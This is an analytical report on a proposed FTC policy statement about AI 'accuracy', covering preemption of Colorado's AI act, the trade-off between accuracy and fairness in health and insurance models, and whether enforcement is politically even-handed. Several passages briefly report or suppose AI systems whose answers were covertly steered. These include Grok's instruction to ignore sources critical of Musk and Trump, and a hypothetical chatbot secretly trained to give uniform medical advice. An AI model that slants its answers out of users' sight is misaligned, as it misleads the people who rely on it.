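Suppose a Denver company sells a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. On its website, the company promises "the most accurate prediction of job performance that our data allow". A warehouse chain uses the program to reject everyone who scores below 60. In its own tests, the vendor finds that the program deducts points for gaps in employment. More women than men have such gaps, so more women fall below 60.

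The vendor knows that a rejected woman could sue and that a court might assign it part of the fault. It can't add points to women's scores, because federal employment law has prohibited adjusting test scores by sex or race since 1991. Instead, it makes the program ignore employment gaps.

If the gaps had no connection with job performance, the program predicts as well as before, so the vendor has kept its promise and the FTC has nothing to complain about. The FTC is concerned with the case where the gaps were slightly useful and the program's share of correct predictions falls, say from 71 to 70 percent. The vendor has then given up some accuracy to reduce its legal risk, while its website still promises the most accurate prediction possible.

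Colorado's act requires the vendor to tell the chain about the update because the update changes the scores. The vendor could write: "From this version on, the score ignores gaps in employment, because they lowered women's scores. In our tests, correct predictions fell from 71 to 70 percent." It could put the same explanation on its website and delete the words "most accurate". Nothing in Colorado's act would prevent the vendor from telling the chain what it was buying.

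The chain itself must tell applicants that it uses the program and explain the program's role to those it rejects. If an applicant's score was low because the program misread his résumé, he could have the error corrected and ask for a human review.

The vendor can therefore obey both laws, and the notice it owes under Colorado's act covers part of the FTC's disclosure. Colorado's act does not clearly require the vendor to explain its motive or change its website, so the vendor would have to do more to satisfy the FTC. If it hid the change, it would risk violating Section 5 and probably Colorado's rule on updates too.

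Many vendors would prefer not to disclose, but their reluctance does not make it impossible to obey both laws. Disclosure could be expensive because the chain might switch to a competitor that advertises 71 percent, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the notice as evidence about the earlier version.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost an arm after being injected with a Wyeth drug, and a Vermont jury found the warning on the label inadequate. Wyeth argued that it could not comply with both Vermont law and the federal rules on drug labels. The Court disagreed, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own. The hiring vendor could likewise comply with both Colorado and federal law by disclosing more.

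### Obeying state law is still no excuse

The Commission writes that "Congress did not provide state-law safe harbors". Even critics of the draft agree that Colorado law would not excuse the vendor for hiding the change. Sayyed cites a 1976 decision in which an appeals court said the FTC could find that the catalog retailer Spiegel had violated Section 5 even if its conduct was proper under Illinois law.

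That principle does not help the FTC show that a state law is preempted. If a state permits a practice but does not require it, a company can obey both state and federal law by stopping. The *Spiegel* court did not have to strike down any Illinois law. Likewise, the FTC could sue the hiring vendor and obtain an order requiring an honest description of the program while SB 26-189 remained in force. The FTC's power over companies that deceive people does not depend on its discussion of preemption.

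FTC action has displaced state law before. In the 1980s, the FTC's Credit Practices Rule banned certain aggressive debt collection tactics that some states explicitly allowed. Creditors sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule. IAPP attributes the result to the FTC's care in limiting the rule to direct conflicts with state law. But that was a binding rule about specific tactics, and IAPP says the FTC takes about seven years to make such a rule.

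### What a policy statement can't do

Section 18 of the FTC Act distinguishes general statements of policy from rules that "define with specificity" which practices are deceptive. To make a rule, the FTC must publish an advance notice, hold informal hearings and be ready to defend the result in court. It allowed a month for comments on the policy statement. Sayyed argues that the FTC is claiming effects for the statement that only a rule could have.

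Public Knowledge and its co-signers doubt that even a rule would be enough. They say Section 18 lets the FTC define deceptive practices, but not set a national standard for AI outputs or override state AI laws in general. This objection holds against a broad rule, but a narrow rule banning a specific deceptive practice could still displace a state law that requires that practice.

*Wyeth* also affects how much weight a court would give the FTC's opinion. The Food and Drug Administration had said in the introduction to a regulation that federal law preempted suits like Levine's. The Court refused to defer, partly because the agency had given the public no chance to comment on that view. Courts give weight to an agency's opinion about preemption only so far as it is thorough, consistent and persuasive. The FTC did ask for comments, which helps it, but its argument is not thorough, since it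 consists of two sentences and one citation. After *Loper Bright*, a court would in any case decide for itself what Section 5 means.

The critics also see a warning in a dispute over internet service. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued a policy statement on keeping the internet open. Three years later, it used those principles against Comcast, which had been interfering with customers' file-sharing programs, and ordered the company to make disclosures and comply with the policy. In 2010 an appeals court threw out the order, writing that "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy." Public Knowledge was one of the two groups whose complaint led to the FCC's order.

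The comparison is only partly apt. The FCC lost because it could not connect its order to a duty Congress had given it, whereas the FTC has explicit power to stop deception. *Comcast* would not prevent the FTC from suing the hiring vendor under Section 5, but the FTC could not win by citing its own policy statement, or use the statement to invalidate Colorado's act.

Under the major-questions doctrine, courts look for clear permission from Congress before letting an agency claim power of vast economic or political significance. Critics invoke it because Congress never mentioned AI design or state AI laws in Section 5. Their argument is strong if the FTC claims a general power to set standards for AI answers and override state laws, but weaker if it claims only to enforce an old ban on deception against a new product, as it did with Workado. The Commission's wording about laws that "require"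 deception fits the narrower claim, but its use of Colorado as the example suggests the broader one.

### How the FTC could improve its case

Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could rely on obstacle preemption, which can apply even when a company could comply with both state and federal law. The Commission would argue that Colorado's act makes hidden steering more likely, because developers under pressure may change their systems in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. For example, the vendor of a hiring tool built on a large language model could easily disclose that it had stopped the tool from considering employment gaps, but thousands of small corrections during post-training might shift scores in ways the vendor itself doesn't understand.

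The FTC could also cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) to answer the objection that Colorado's act only creates liability and doesn't order companies to do anything. The Supreme Court held in that case that federal law preempted a suit over a car without an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a successful suit would have penalized Honda for its choice. Under *Geier*, a lawsuit for damages can interfere with federal policy much as a direct order can.

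This argument is better than the one in the draft, but it has two gaps. Public Knowledge and its co-signers note that *Geier* involved a binding federal regulation, and the FTC has none on AI steering. The Commission would also need evidence that Colorado's act leads companies to conceal what they do. The act seems more likely to do the opposite, since it requires developers to document limitations and updates and punishes them if they don't. Sayyed adds that courts presume against preemption in areas states have traditionally regulated, including consumer protection, and that the burden of making a disclosure is not enough of an obstacle to justify preemption.

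Even a vendor that can't explain every correction could tell its customers that it trained the program to reduce differences between groups and that this may affect the program's predictions. The FTC would have its strongest case against a company that could not honestly describe its adjustments at all, but such a company is hard to think of.

### Other states and Congress

The Commission has not said how far its theory extends. The news service Stateline asked it whether any state or city laws currently violated federal law and received no response. The answer depends on what it means for a law to "require" deception. If the state must actually order a company to mislead people, the theory may reach no existing AI law. If pressure from possible lawsuits is enough, it could reach many:

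- **Discrimination laws that apply to software.** Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating. That gives vendors much the same reason to adjust their systems as Colorado's act does.
- **Safety rules for chatbots.** California and New York require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. These laws change answers more directly than SB 26-189 does, but few users would feel deceived by the referral.
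- **Audit and transparency laws.** New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias and to publish a summary. Such laws mainly add information, as Public Knowledge and its co-signers argue, so they are poor targets for a theory about deception.

A company can avoid a conflict with any of these laws through disclosure, as the hiring vendor could in Colorado. The FTC would therefore have to show, for each law, why disclosure was not enough.

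Congress could settle the matter more simply by passing a statute that expressly preempts state AI laws. Trump's order asked his advisers to draft one, in a section separate from the FTC's assignment. A federal bill to override state laws was stuck in committee in early June, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), though that article gives the old start date for Colorado's law. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's act to start on January 1, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions.

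## Accuracy and anti-discrimination rules in health care and insurance

In objecting to Colorado's law, the Commission assumes that developers give up some accuracy when they reduce uneven effects on protected groups. Whether they have to is partly a matter of arithmetic and depends on what the model was predicting. Health care and insurance are good fields for checking this because researchers have measured the errors there and states have written detailed rules.

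### Six hundred places for two thousand patients

Suppose a hospital runs a nursing program that helps chronically ill people avoid hospital stays. The program has 600 places, and the hospital has 2,000 patients, half in group A and half in group B. Without the program, 300 people in group A and 200 in group B will need a hospital stay next year. A model uses medical records to classify patients as high or low risk. Without the program, 60 percent of high-risk patients and 10 percent of low-risk patients will need a stay. Group A has 400 high-risk patients and group B has 200.

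If the hospital gives every high-risk patient a place, it reaches 360 of the 500 people who will need hospital care, but group A gets twice as many places as group B. If the hospital instead gives each group 300 places to close that gap, it has to replace 100 high-risk patients from group A with low-risk patients from group B, because group B has no more high-risk patients. The patients who lose their places each have a 60 percent chance of needing hospital care, while those who replace them have a 10 percent chance, so the program reaches 50 fewer of the people who will need it.

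The FTC is correct that equalizing the groups' shares will reduce accuracy if a model's risk estimates are right for both groups. In that case, ranking everyone by risk is the best way to fill the places.

Even the accurate model misses 20 percent of the people in group A who will need a stay and 40 percent of those in group B. In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that when the groups' true rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a model can't give scores that mean the same thing in both groups and also make its mistakes equally often in both. A developer has to choose between these two properties, and the customer can't tell from a promise of "accuracy" which one it chose.

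Suppose the vendor had trained the model on last year's medical bills instead of illness. Half of the high-risk patients in group A, 200 people, live far from a clinic and rarely see a doctor, so their bills are small. The model would leave them out and select in their place low-risk patients in group B who had expensive routine procedures.

| How the hospital fills 600 places | Group A | Group B | People reached who need a stay | Correct predictions |
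|---|---|---|---|---|
| By risk of a hospital stay | 400 | 200 | 360 of 500 | 81% |
| Equal shares, by risk within each group | 300 | 300 | 310 of 500 | 76% |
| By last year's bills | 200 | 400 | 260 of 500 | 71% |

A hospital that switched from predicting bills to predicting illness would double the number of places for group A and reach 100 more people who need help. Even the crude equal split is more accurate than the model trained on bills. So equalizing outcomes can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model the company starts with. A gap between groups doesn't by itself show which will happen, so the company has to check the predictions against what it actually wants to know.

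### The hospital algorithm that predicted bills

The example with the bills simplifies a real case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that a large teaching hospital used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a risk score in the top 3 percent for the extra help.

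The researchers compared each patient's score with the number of chronic conditions the patient had. At the cutoff for the top 3 percent, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The disparity arose because it predicted costs rather than illness. Among equally sick patients, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs per year, partly because they had less access to care. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

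The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data to test the effect of changing the target. The top 3 percent of patients chosen by a model trained on total costs had 10.5 percent of all active chronic conditions among the patients. A model that predicted chronic conditions instead found more illness and reduced the racial gap. Its top 3 percent had 14.8 percent of the conditions, and 26.7 percent of that group was Black, compared with 14.1 percent under the cost model.

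The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting costs. Its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of total costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the model trained on costs, so a hospital that wanted to forecast its bills would have had reason to object to the change. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, and people who seldom see doctors have fewer diagnoses.

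The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. The company and the researchers then tried a score that combined predicted costs with predicted health. This reduced by 84 percent the excess of chronic illness among Black patients compared with others who had the same score.

Under the FTC's theory, this correction should be safe if the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, because the new target is closer to that goal. The original product might be harder to defend. If a vendor advertised a tool for finding the sickest patients but trained it to find the most expensive ones, the tool would have been built for an objective that customers might not expect. Whether the vendor deceived anyone would depend on what it told the hospitals.

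### Newer evidence, and a warning about deleting race

Chatbots can make a related mistake. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that kept the same clinical details but described the patient differently. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. For some patients described as gay or transgender, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors thought was warranted.

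Training those differences away would probably improve the advice, since income doesn't change what a scan would find. This evidence is closer to the FTC's concerns than the hospital study, because people ask chatbots medical questions directly. Some differences between groups are still accurate, because some diseases are more common in some populations, and a good doctor takes that into account.

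Missing data can also make a system less accurate for one group. In a joint comment, the Massachusetts Attorney General cites a July 2026 *New York Times* report on a genetic tool for predicting disease. The tool's developers had a lot of data, but so much of it came from white people that the tool was less accurate for everyone else. Adding data from other populations would narrow the gap without making the tool less accurate for white patients.

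Removing race from a model to avoid discrimination can make its predictions less reliable. In a 2023 study of 4,230 people who had had surgery for colorectal cancer, Khor and colleagues found that a model that left out race and ethnicity predicted recurrence less reliably for some minority patients than one that included them. A state law that forced developers to delete such information would be a better example of suppressed accuracy for the FTC to cite than Colorado's AI act.

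### What the states require

Colorado's legislature passed SB 21-169, an insurance law, in 2021, before the state's AI act. The insurance law deals more directly with what models produce. It prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics.

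The definition of unfair discrimination in SB 21-169 covers uneven effects, but only when the data an insurer uses correlate with a protected characteristic and the resulting harm to that group exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs. If a car insurer's model charges one group 12 percent more than another, and the first group's claims cost 8 percent more, the insurer can defend an 8 percent difference in price. Only the other 4 points are in question, and removing them would bring prices closer to the cost of the claims.

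On that reading, the law requires insurers to remove a kind of inaccuracy. The FTC could answer that the meaning of "reasonable" is unclear, so a cautious insurer might also remove some of the 8 percent. Doing so would reduce accuracy, even though the law doesn't require it.

The Colorado Division of Insurance put much of the law into practice through its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which deals mainly with governance. An earlier version had applied to life insurers since 2023. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), the amended rule took effect for car and health insurers on October 15, 2025, and they have had to produce evidence of compliance on request since July 1, 2026. They must have documented principles for how they design, use and monitor their models.

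Colorado has moved more slowly on numerical testing. In a 2023 draft for life insurers, the state's insurance division proposed requiring further tests to find the variable responsible for any statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates or 5 percent in price. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (September 2025), the law firm Debevoise was still advising insurers to watch for the state's testing guidance.

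Insurers generally don't know their customers' race, so under the draft they would estimate it from names and addresses. The FTC calls this kind of method "dodgy" in its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* and cites criticism of its high error rates for minorities. The complaint is reasonable, since wrong guesses can make a racial gap look smaller or larger than it is. Asking customers to volunteer their race would give better data, though those who answer might not be typical.

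Other states' rules mostly concern how a company reaches a decision:

| Rule | What the company must do | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2024 guidance on insurance underwriting and pricing | Test for uneven effects, justify any it finds, and look for a less discriminatory method | May replace a variable if another serves the same purpose |
| California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Consider the patient's own medical history, and have a doctor or other qualified professional make any denial based on medical need | May need more individual data, but a person makes the denial |
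| Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026 | Avoid developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully | None merely because results are uneven |

California's rule applies to utilization review, in which a health plan decides whether to pay for a treatment. The rule is likely to make coverage decisions more accurate, because a model that has learned how long most people need rehabilitation can be badly wrong about a particular patient. Colorado legislators took a similar approach in House Bill 26-1139, one aim of which is to "preserve the central role of licensed clinicians". The Colorado Hospital Association's *AI in Health Care* (2026) advises hospitals that the state's 2026 laws create new duties in clinical work and utilization review.

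None of these rules requires a company to give every group the same result. In health insurance, Congress has done more than the states to keep insurers from using accurate predictions. Since 2014, federal law has barred insurers in the individual and small-group markets from charging sick people more, although illness predicts medical costs very well. Customers in those markets therefore have little reason to expect the price that most accurately reflects their health.

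### Whether SB 26-189 exempts them

Colorado's original AI act treated insurers subject to SB 21-169 and the rules under it as fully compliant. It also had broad exemptions for three groups in health care: organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law; AI systems authorized by the Food and Drug Administration; and systems with a federal health IT certification. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026), those exemptions do not carry over in their earlier form.

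Colorado's replacement AI law, SB 189, makes "sector-specific accommodations" for HIPAA-covered organizations, insurers and creditors, according to Holland & Knight's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. Health care and insurance both remain at least partly subject to the act, and the Colorado Hospital Association is helping its members prepare for it.

The exemption matters less to an insurer than it might seem, because the pressure to narrow gaps comes mostly from SB 21-169, a Colorado law that still contains a duty to prevent uneven effects. The FTC's draft does not name that law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and its co-signers point out that the only state AI regulation the Commission names is Colorado's AI act. That act, which the FTC uses as its example, no longer contains such a duty.

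### Who would be deceived

Patients rarely choose the model that ranks them for a nursing program. A vendor sells it to the hospital, and the patient may never learn that it exists. The FTC's abstract describes the proposed statement as concerning companies that "market" AI systems, but patients and policyholders seldom see that marketing. It is hard to argue that marketing misled people who never saw it, or that it affected their decisions when someone else chose the product.

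The hospital is a better candidate for the deceived party, because it read the sales material and paid for the product. But the FTC's 1983 letter on deception says the agency judges a claim by its effect on the audience the seller was addressing, such as doctors in the case of a drug advertisement. A large hospital's buyers can ask what a model predicts and how the vendor tested it. They also know that discrimination law applies to hospitals, so they would probably expect a vendor to check for bias. A vendor that lied when they asked could still violate Section 5.

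The theory fits a health chatbot much better. People who ask it about chest pain have often seen the developer's claims and will act on the answer, and the FTC presumes that health claims are material. If the developer had secretly trained the chatbot to recommend the same tests for every group regardless of medical need, the FTC would have a good case. Colorado's AI act would not have required that training.

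### What the FTC can reach

Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, the FTC Act applies to the business of insurance only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". In *FTC v. National Casualty* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from acting against two insurers' advertising in states that had their own laws against deceptive insurance advertisements. The Court rejected the FTC's argument that a state's general ban was not enough to count as regulation.

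Colorado regulates insurers' advertising and, through SB 21-169, their models. The FTC would therefore have great difficulty suing a Colorado insurer over how it adjusts a pricing model. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law also does not "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. This provision gives SB 21-169 a strong defense against the FTC's preemption theory, but it is less certain to protect SB 26-189, which legislators wrote for many industries.

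A software vendor has less protection from the FTC than an insurer does. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked an outside panel of chiropractors whether treatments and charges were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the panel's review was not the business of insurance, partly because it did not spread risk among policyholders. A vendor that sells a health plan an AI system for reviewing claims does much the same job as the panel, so the FTC could probably sue it for lying about the system.

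The FTC would find it harder to gather facts about insurers first, because its section 6(b) power generally does not extend to the business of insurance. It can study that business only when a majority of the Senate or House commerce committee asks it to.

The FTC's authority over many hospitals is also limited. Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and section 4 of the FTC Act defines a corporation as one that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members. More than half of US community hospitals are nonprofits, and state or local governments run many of the others. However, in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the Commission act against a nonprofit association because it brought substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The FTC would usually lack jurisdiction over a charitable hospital that keeps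 its surplus for patient care, but it would have jurisdiction over an investor-owned hospital chain.

The Commission could therefore sue most of the companies that build these models, but not many of the organizations that use them.

### The civil-rights case, and the replies to it

The civil-rights and consumer groups argue that the FTC has the relationship between bias and accuracy backwards. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, Odette Williamson says that testing AI systems and removing bias make them "more accurate, not less". The ACLU calls the choice between accuracy and nondiscrimination a "false dichotomy" and gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

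The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other signers are right about that algorithm and the hospital one, but their claim that none of the legal adjustments they describe reduces accuracy is too broad. In the nursing program, the equal split did reduce accuracy because the two groups' true rates differed. The signers could more safely say that the law seldom requires such a split.

The Lawyers' Committee and its co-signers also doubt that AI predictions are very accurate to begin with. They cite research suggesting that AI can't reliably forecast human behavior, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent. But a weak prediction can still be useful. Even though the hospital's model was wrong about 40 percent of the patients it flagged as high risk, the equal split left 50 more people without help.

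EPIC and the ACLU have a better argument than the FTC about what consumers expect. EPIC says people expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. The ACLU builds on the draft's exception for unprotected speech. It argues that illegal discrimination is also unprotected, so by the Commission's own logic people shouldn't expect that either. The FTC could reply that patients may expect a lawful system without knowing that complying with the law made it less accurate, but this reply applies only if the system did become less accurate.

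EPIC supports its argument with a July 2026 poll by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The poll found that 75 percent of respondents wanted companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it doesn't discriminate, and 66 percent supported testing for racial and gender bias before use. This shows what people want the law to require, but it is weaker evidence of what they think companies do now, since people who assume companies already test for bias might see less need for a new law.

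The groups' most practical worry is that companies will stop looking for bias. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), written for the financial industry, gives them some support by advising lenders and their vendors to consider whether the FTC could describe their bias testing and output adjustments as "suppressing accuracy". Testing alone changes no output, so it can't be steering. But a test that finds a gap creates a record that the company knew about it, and a company that fears both the state and the FTC may prefer not to test. It would then miss errors like the one in the hospital algorithm, which the researchers found by comparing Black and white patients. The Commission could reduce this risk by saying in the final statement that testing for bias, and fixing errors it reveals, is not deceptive.

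### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The FTC's draft is part of a wider federal effort against disparate-impact liability, under which a company can be liable for a practice's uneven effects even if it did not intend them. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop prioritizing enforcement of this liability and made it federal policy to eliminate its use "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the draft refers to an order on this subject and appears to apply similar reasoning.

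In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that the main federal law on credit discrimination covers only intentional discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion in June. On August 7 the FTC announced that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The FTC said it would still pursue lenders that discriminate on purpose.

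In August, the Commission supplied some of the reasoning missing from its July draft. It argued that almost any policy affects groups differently and that a company can reliably protect itself only by balancing its results by race. The law normally lets a company defend a practice that serves a legitimate need, which should protect a hospital that ranks patients by a sound measure of illness. The Commission replied that this defense often gives little protection in practice. If so, companies may equalize results more than the law requires, as the hospital did when it split the places evenly. This is a coherent account of how accuracy could suffer, but the Commission supports it with legal commentary and court opinions, not with measurements of what companies have done to their models.

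The FTC also writes that disparate-impact liability serves no beneficial purpose, because ordinary discrimination law already deals with intentional bias. The hospital algorithm is a difficult case for that view, because a claim of intentional discrimination would probably have failed. The algorithm did not use race, and nobody has shown that its maker meant to disadvantage Black patients. The Commission could fairly answer that researchers found the error, and the maker worked on a correction, without a lawsuit.

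The federal retreat leaves the state rules in place, so an insurer in Denver still has to comply with SB 21-169. In a footnote, the FTC says that its August statement "does not preempt federal, state, or local laws", which is a more modest position than the one it took on Colorado in July. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) points out that disparate impact also remains in some federal statutes, including the one on employment discrimination, and that neither an agency nor the president can repeal those statutes.

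## Even-handed enforcement and what has happened since July

The FTC can't investigate every company that shapes a chatbot's answers, so it would have to pick a few, and critics expect politics to guide the choice. According to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), a former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked the agency to publish a quarterly "schedule of values" so companies would know which ideologies to support.

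### Grok and Anthropic

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation base their prediction on how the government has treated xAI and Anthropic. They say that neither the FTC nor the rest of the Trump administration has investigated or penalized xAI, although Grok's altered answers in 2025 were the kind of conduct the draft describes. In February 2026, by contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In June the administration temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

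The claim about xAI is a little too strong. The FTC questioned seven chatbot companies in September 2025, including xAI but not Anthropic. But that inquiry was about children's safety, not Grok's politics. The FTC also keeps most investigations confidential, so outsiders can say only that no action over Grok's altered answers has become public.

The three groups also point out that xAI announced a military contract worth up to $200 million shortly after Grok praised Hitler. But the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same ceiling that summer. The award shows that the incident did xAI little harm, but it doesn't show that the government preferred xAI to its competitors.

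The administration says its conflict with Anthropic is about military authority. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A government can reasonably refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the dispute over terms did not concern hidden steering. Still, Trump made the company's politics part of the quarrel, and he threatened in a post "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't cooperate while agencies phased out its products. If the FTC ever sued Anthropic over a chatbot's ideology, the company's lawyers would quote that post in its defense.

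The FTC could say that it brought no steering case over Grok in 2025 because it had not yet announced its theory, but that would not explain how it chose its examples in 2026. By then xAI had publicly acknowledged several faulty instructions to Grok, including one to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. The Commission quoted Grok's slogan in the draft, but illustrated the danger of steering with a remark attributed to an Anthropic employee. This choice is better evidence of uneven treatment than the military contract, because the Commission made it itself and had a stronger example available. The Commission could answer much of the criticism by using the Grok instruction as an example in the final statement.

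Musk's social network, X, has also asked the FTC to end a 2022 privacy order, and the agency opened public comment on the request on June 3, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). X says the order blocks its work on AI. Companies may make such requests, and asking for comment is routine. The FTC's reasons for its decision will be better evidence of whether it is even-handed than the fact that it considered the request.

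The three groups also expect the FTC to favor some states. They say thirty states, many of them conservative, have passed laws on election deepfakes, which could also lead companies to steer their systems, and they doubt that the FTC will object to the laws in Florida or Texas. This comparison is weaker because many deepfake laws require a label, which gives viewers more information, and a user whose chatbot refuses to make a fake video of a candidate can see the refusal. The FTC could fairly say that such laws seldom lead to hidden changes. By the same reasoning, though, it should not object to Colorado's act, which requires notices and doesn't order anyone to hide a change.

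### The "censorship" inquiry and Media Matters

The FTC had already treated political slant as a consumer protection problem. In February 2025 it asked the public for examples of technology platforms that had restricted users because of their opinions. "Tech firms should not be bullying their users," Ferguson said at the time. The Commission was concerned, among other things, that platforms might have misled people by enforcing rules that didn't match their published policies. The AI draft applies similar reasoning to training instead of content moderation.

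The three groups say the inquiry seemed to work as pressure, because Meta later loosened its rules on anti-gay and anti-transgender language. But Meta had announced looser rules on January 7, 2025, six weeks before the inquiry opened, so any pressure behind them came from somewhere else. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether Meta was responding to threats he had made, he said "probably".

The FTC's dispute with Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, gives the critics better evidence. In 2023 the group reported that X was showing major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Advertisers left, and X sued. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, saying it was investigating whether organizations had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts. Media Matters went to court, and in August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand,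 finding it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. She relied partly on hostile remarks about Media Matters by people whom Ferguson had later hired. In October an appeals court refused to suspend her order while the FTC appealed.

Sooknanan acted before the FTC had accused Media Matters of anything. Answering a broad demand for documents is expensive, and the group said the demand had already made it more cautious about what it published. An AI developer could make the same argument if the FTC demanded its training records soon after the company's executives criticized the president. But the developer would need evidence of motive, and Media Matters found more of that in public than agencies usually leave.

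### When pressure becomes unlawful

Jawboning, or official pressure on private speakers, isn't always unlawful, since officials may criticize companies and try to persuade them. The Supreme Court explained when persuasion becomes unlawful coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the National Rifle Association, she told them she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to stop.

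The Court unanimously let the NRA's case go forward. A plaintiff must show conduct that people could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

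The FTC's draft meets this test only in part. The agency has power over AI companies, and it warns them that steering may violate Section 5. But the draft doesn't identify any AI answer that a company must change, which also weakens the comparison with *Bantam Books*. No developer has said publicly that it took the draft as a threat. A company that sued over the text alone would probably lose.

Suppose an FTC official calls the developer whose chatbot moves overlooked physicists up its lists. The official mentions the policy statement, says the agency is looking into the company's billing practices, and adds that the inquiry could end quickly if the company changed the lists back. The NRA accused Vullo of doing almost the same thing. The company would have a strong case even if its billing practices were illegal. Some of the insurance in *Vullo* was illegal too, and the Court said this did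 not excuse using the violations to suppress speech.

The developer might never bring that case. Changing a ranking takes almost no effort, while a fight with the FTC could last years, and no outsider would know why the list had changed. Even if the developer won, it might not receive compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ended the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in 2026 partly to deal with this. As the three groups describe it, the bill would let AI companies sue federal officials who coerce them into adding, changing or removing what their systems write.

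The draft's pressure on developers is hard to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political even-handedness in the autumn of 2025, well before the draft. Trump's order on government purchasing had come out a few months earlier, so the companies may have acted more to keep federal customers than out of fear of the FTC. They may also simply have wanted less biased models. Since July, law firms have advised clients to review their disclosures, but nobody has shown that a developer changed its model because of the draft.

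The three groups also argue that the statement could weaken the FTC's other enforcement. The agency has too few people to litigate every dispute, so it depends on companies believing that it wins the cases it brings. Judges have often relied on its merger guidelines because the guidelines were well grounded in law. If the FTC publishes theories that it doesn't enforce, or that courts reject, more companies will go to trial instead of settling, including those accused of ordinary fraud.

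### Why the vote was 2-0

Only two people sat on the five-member Commission in July 2026, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) cites the March letter that TechFreedom had addressed to them. A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, had left in late 2025 to become the top federal prosecutor in Utah.

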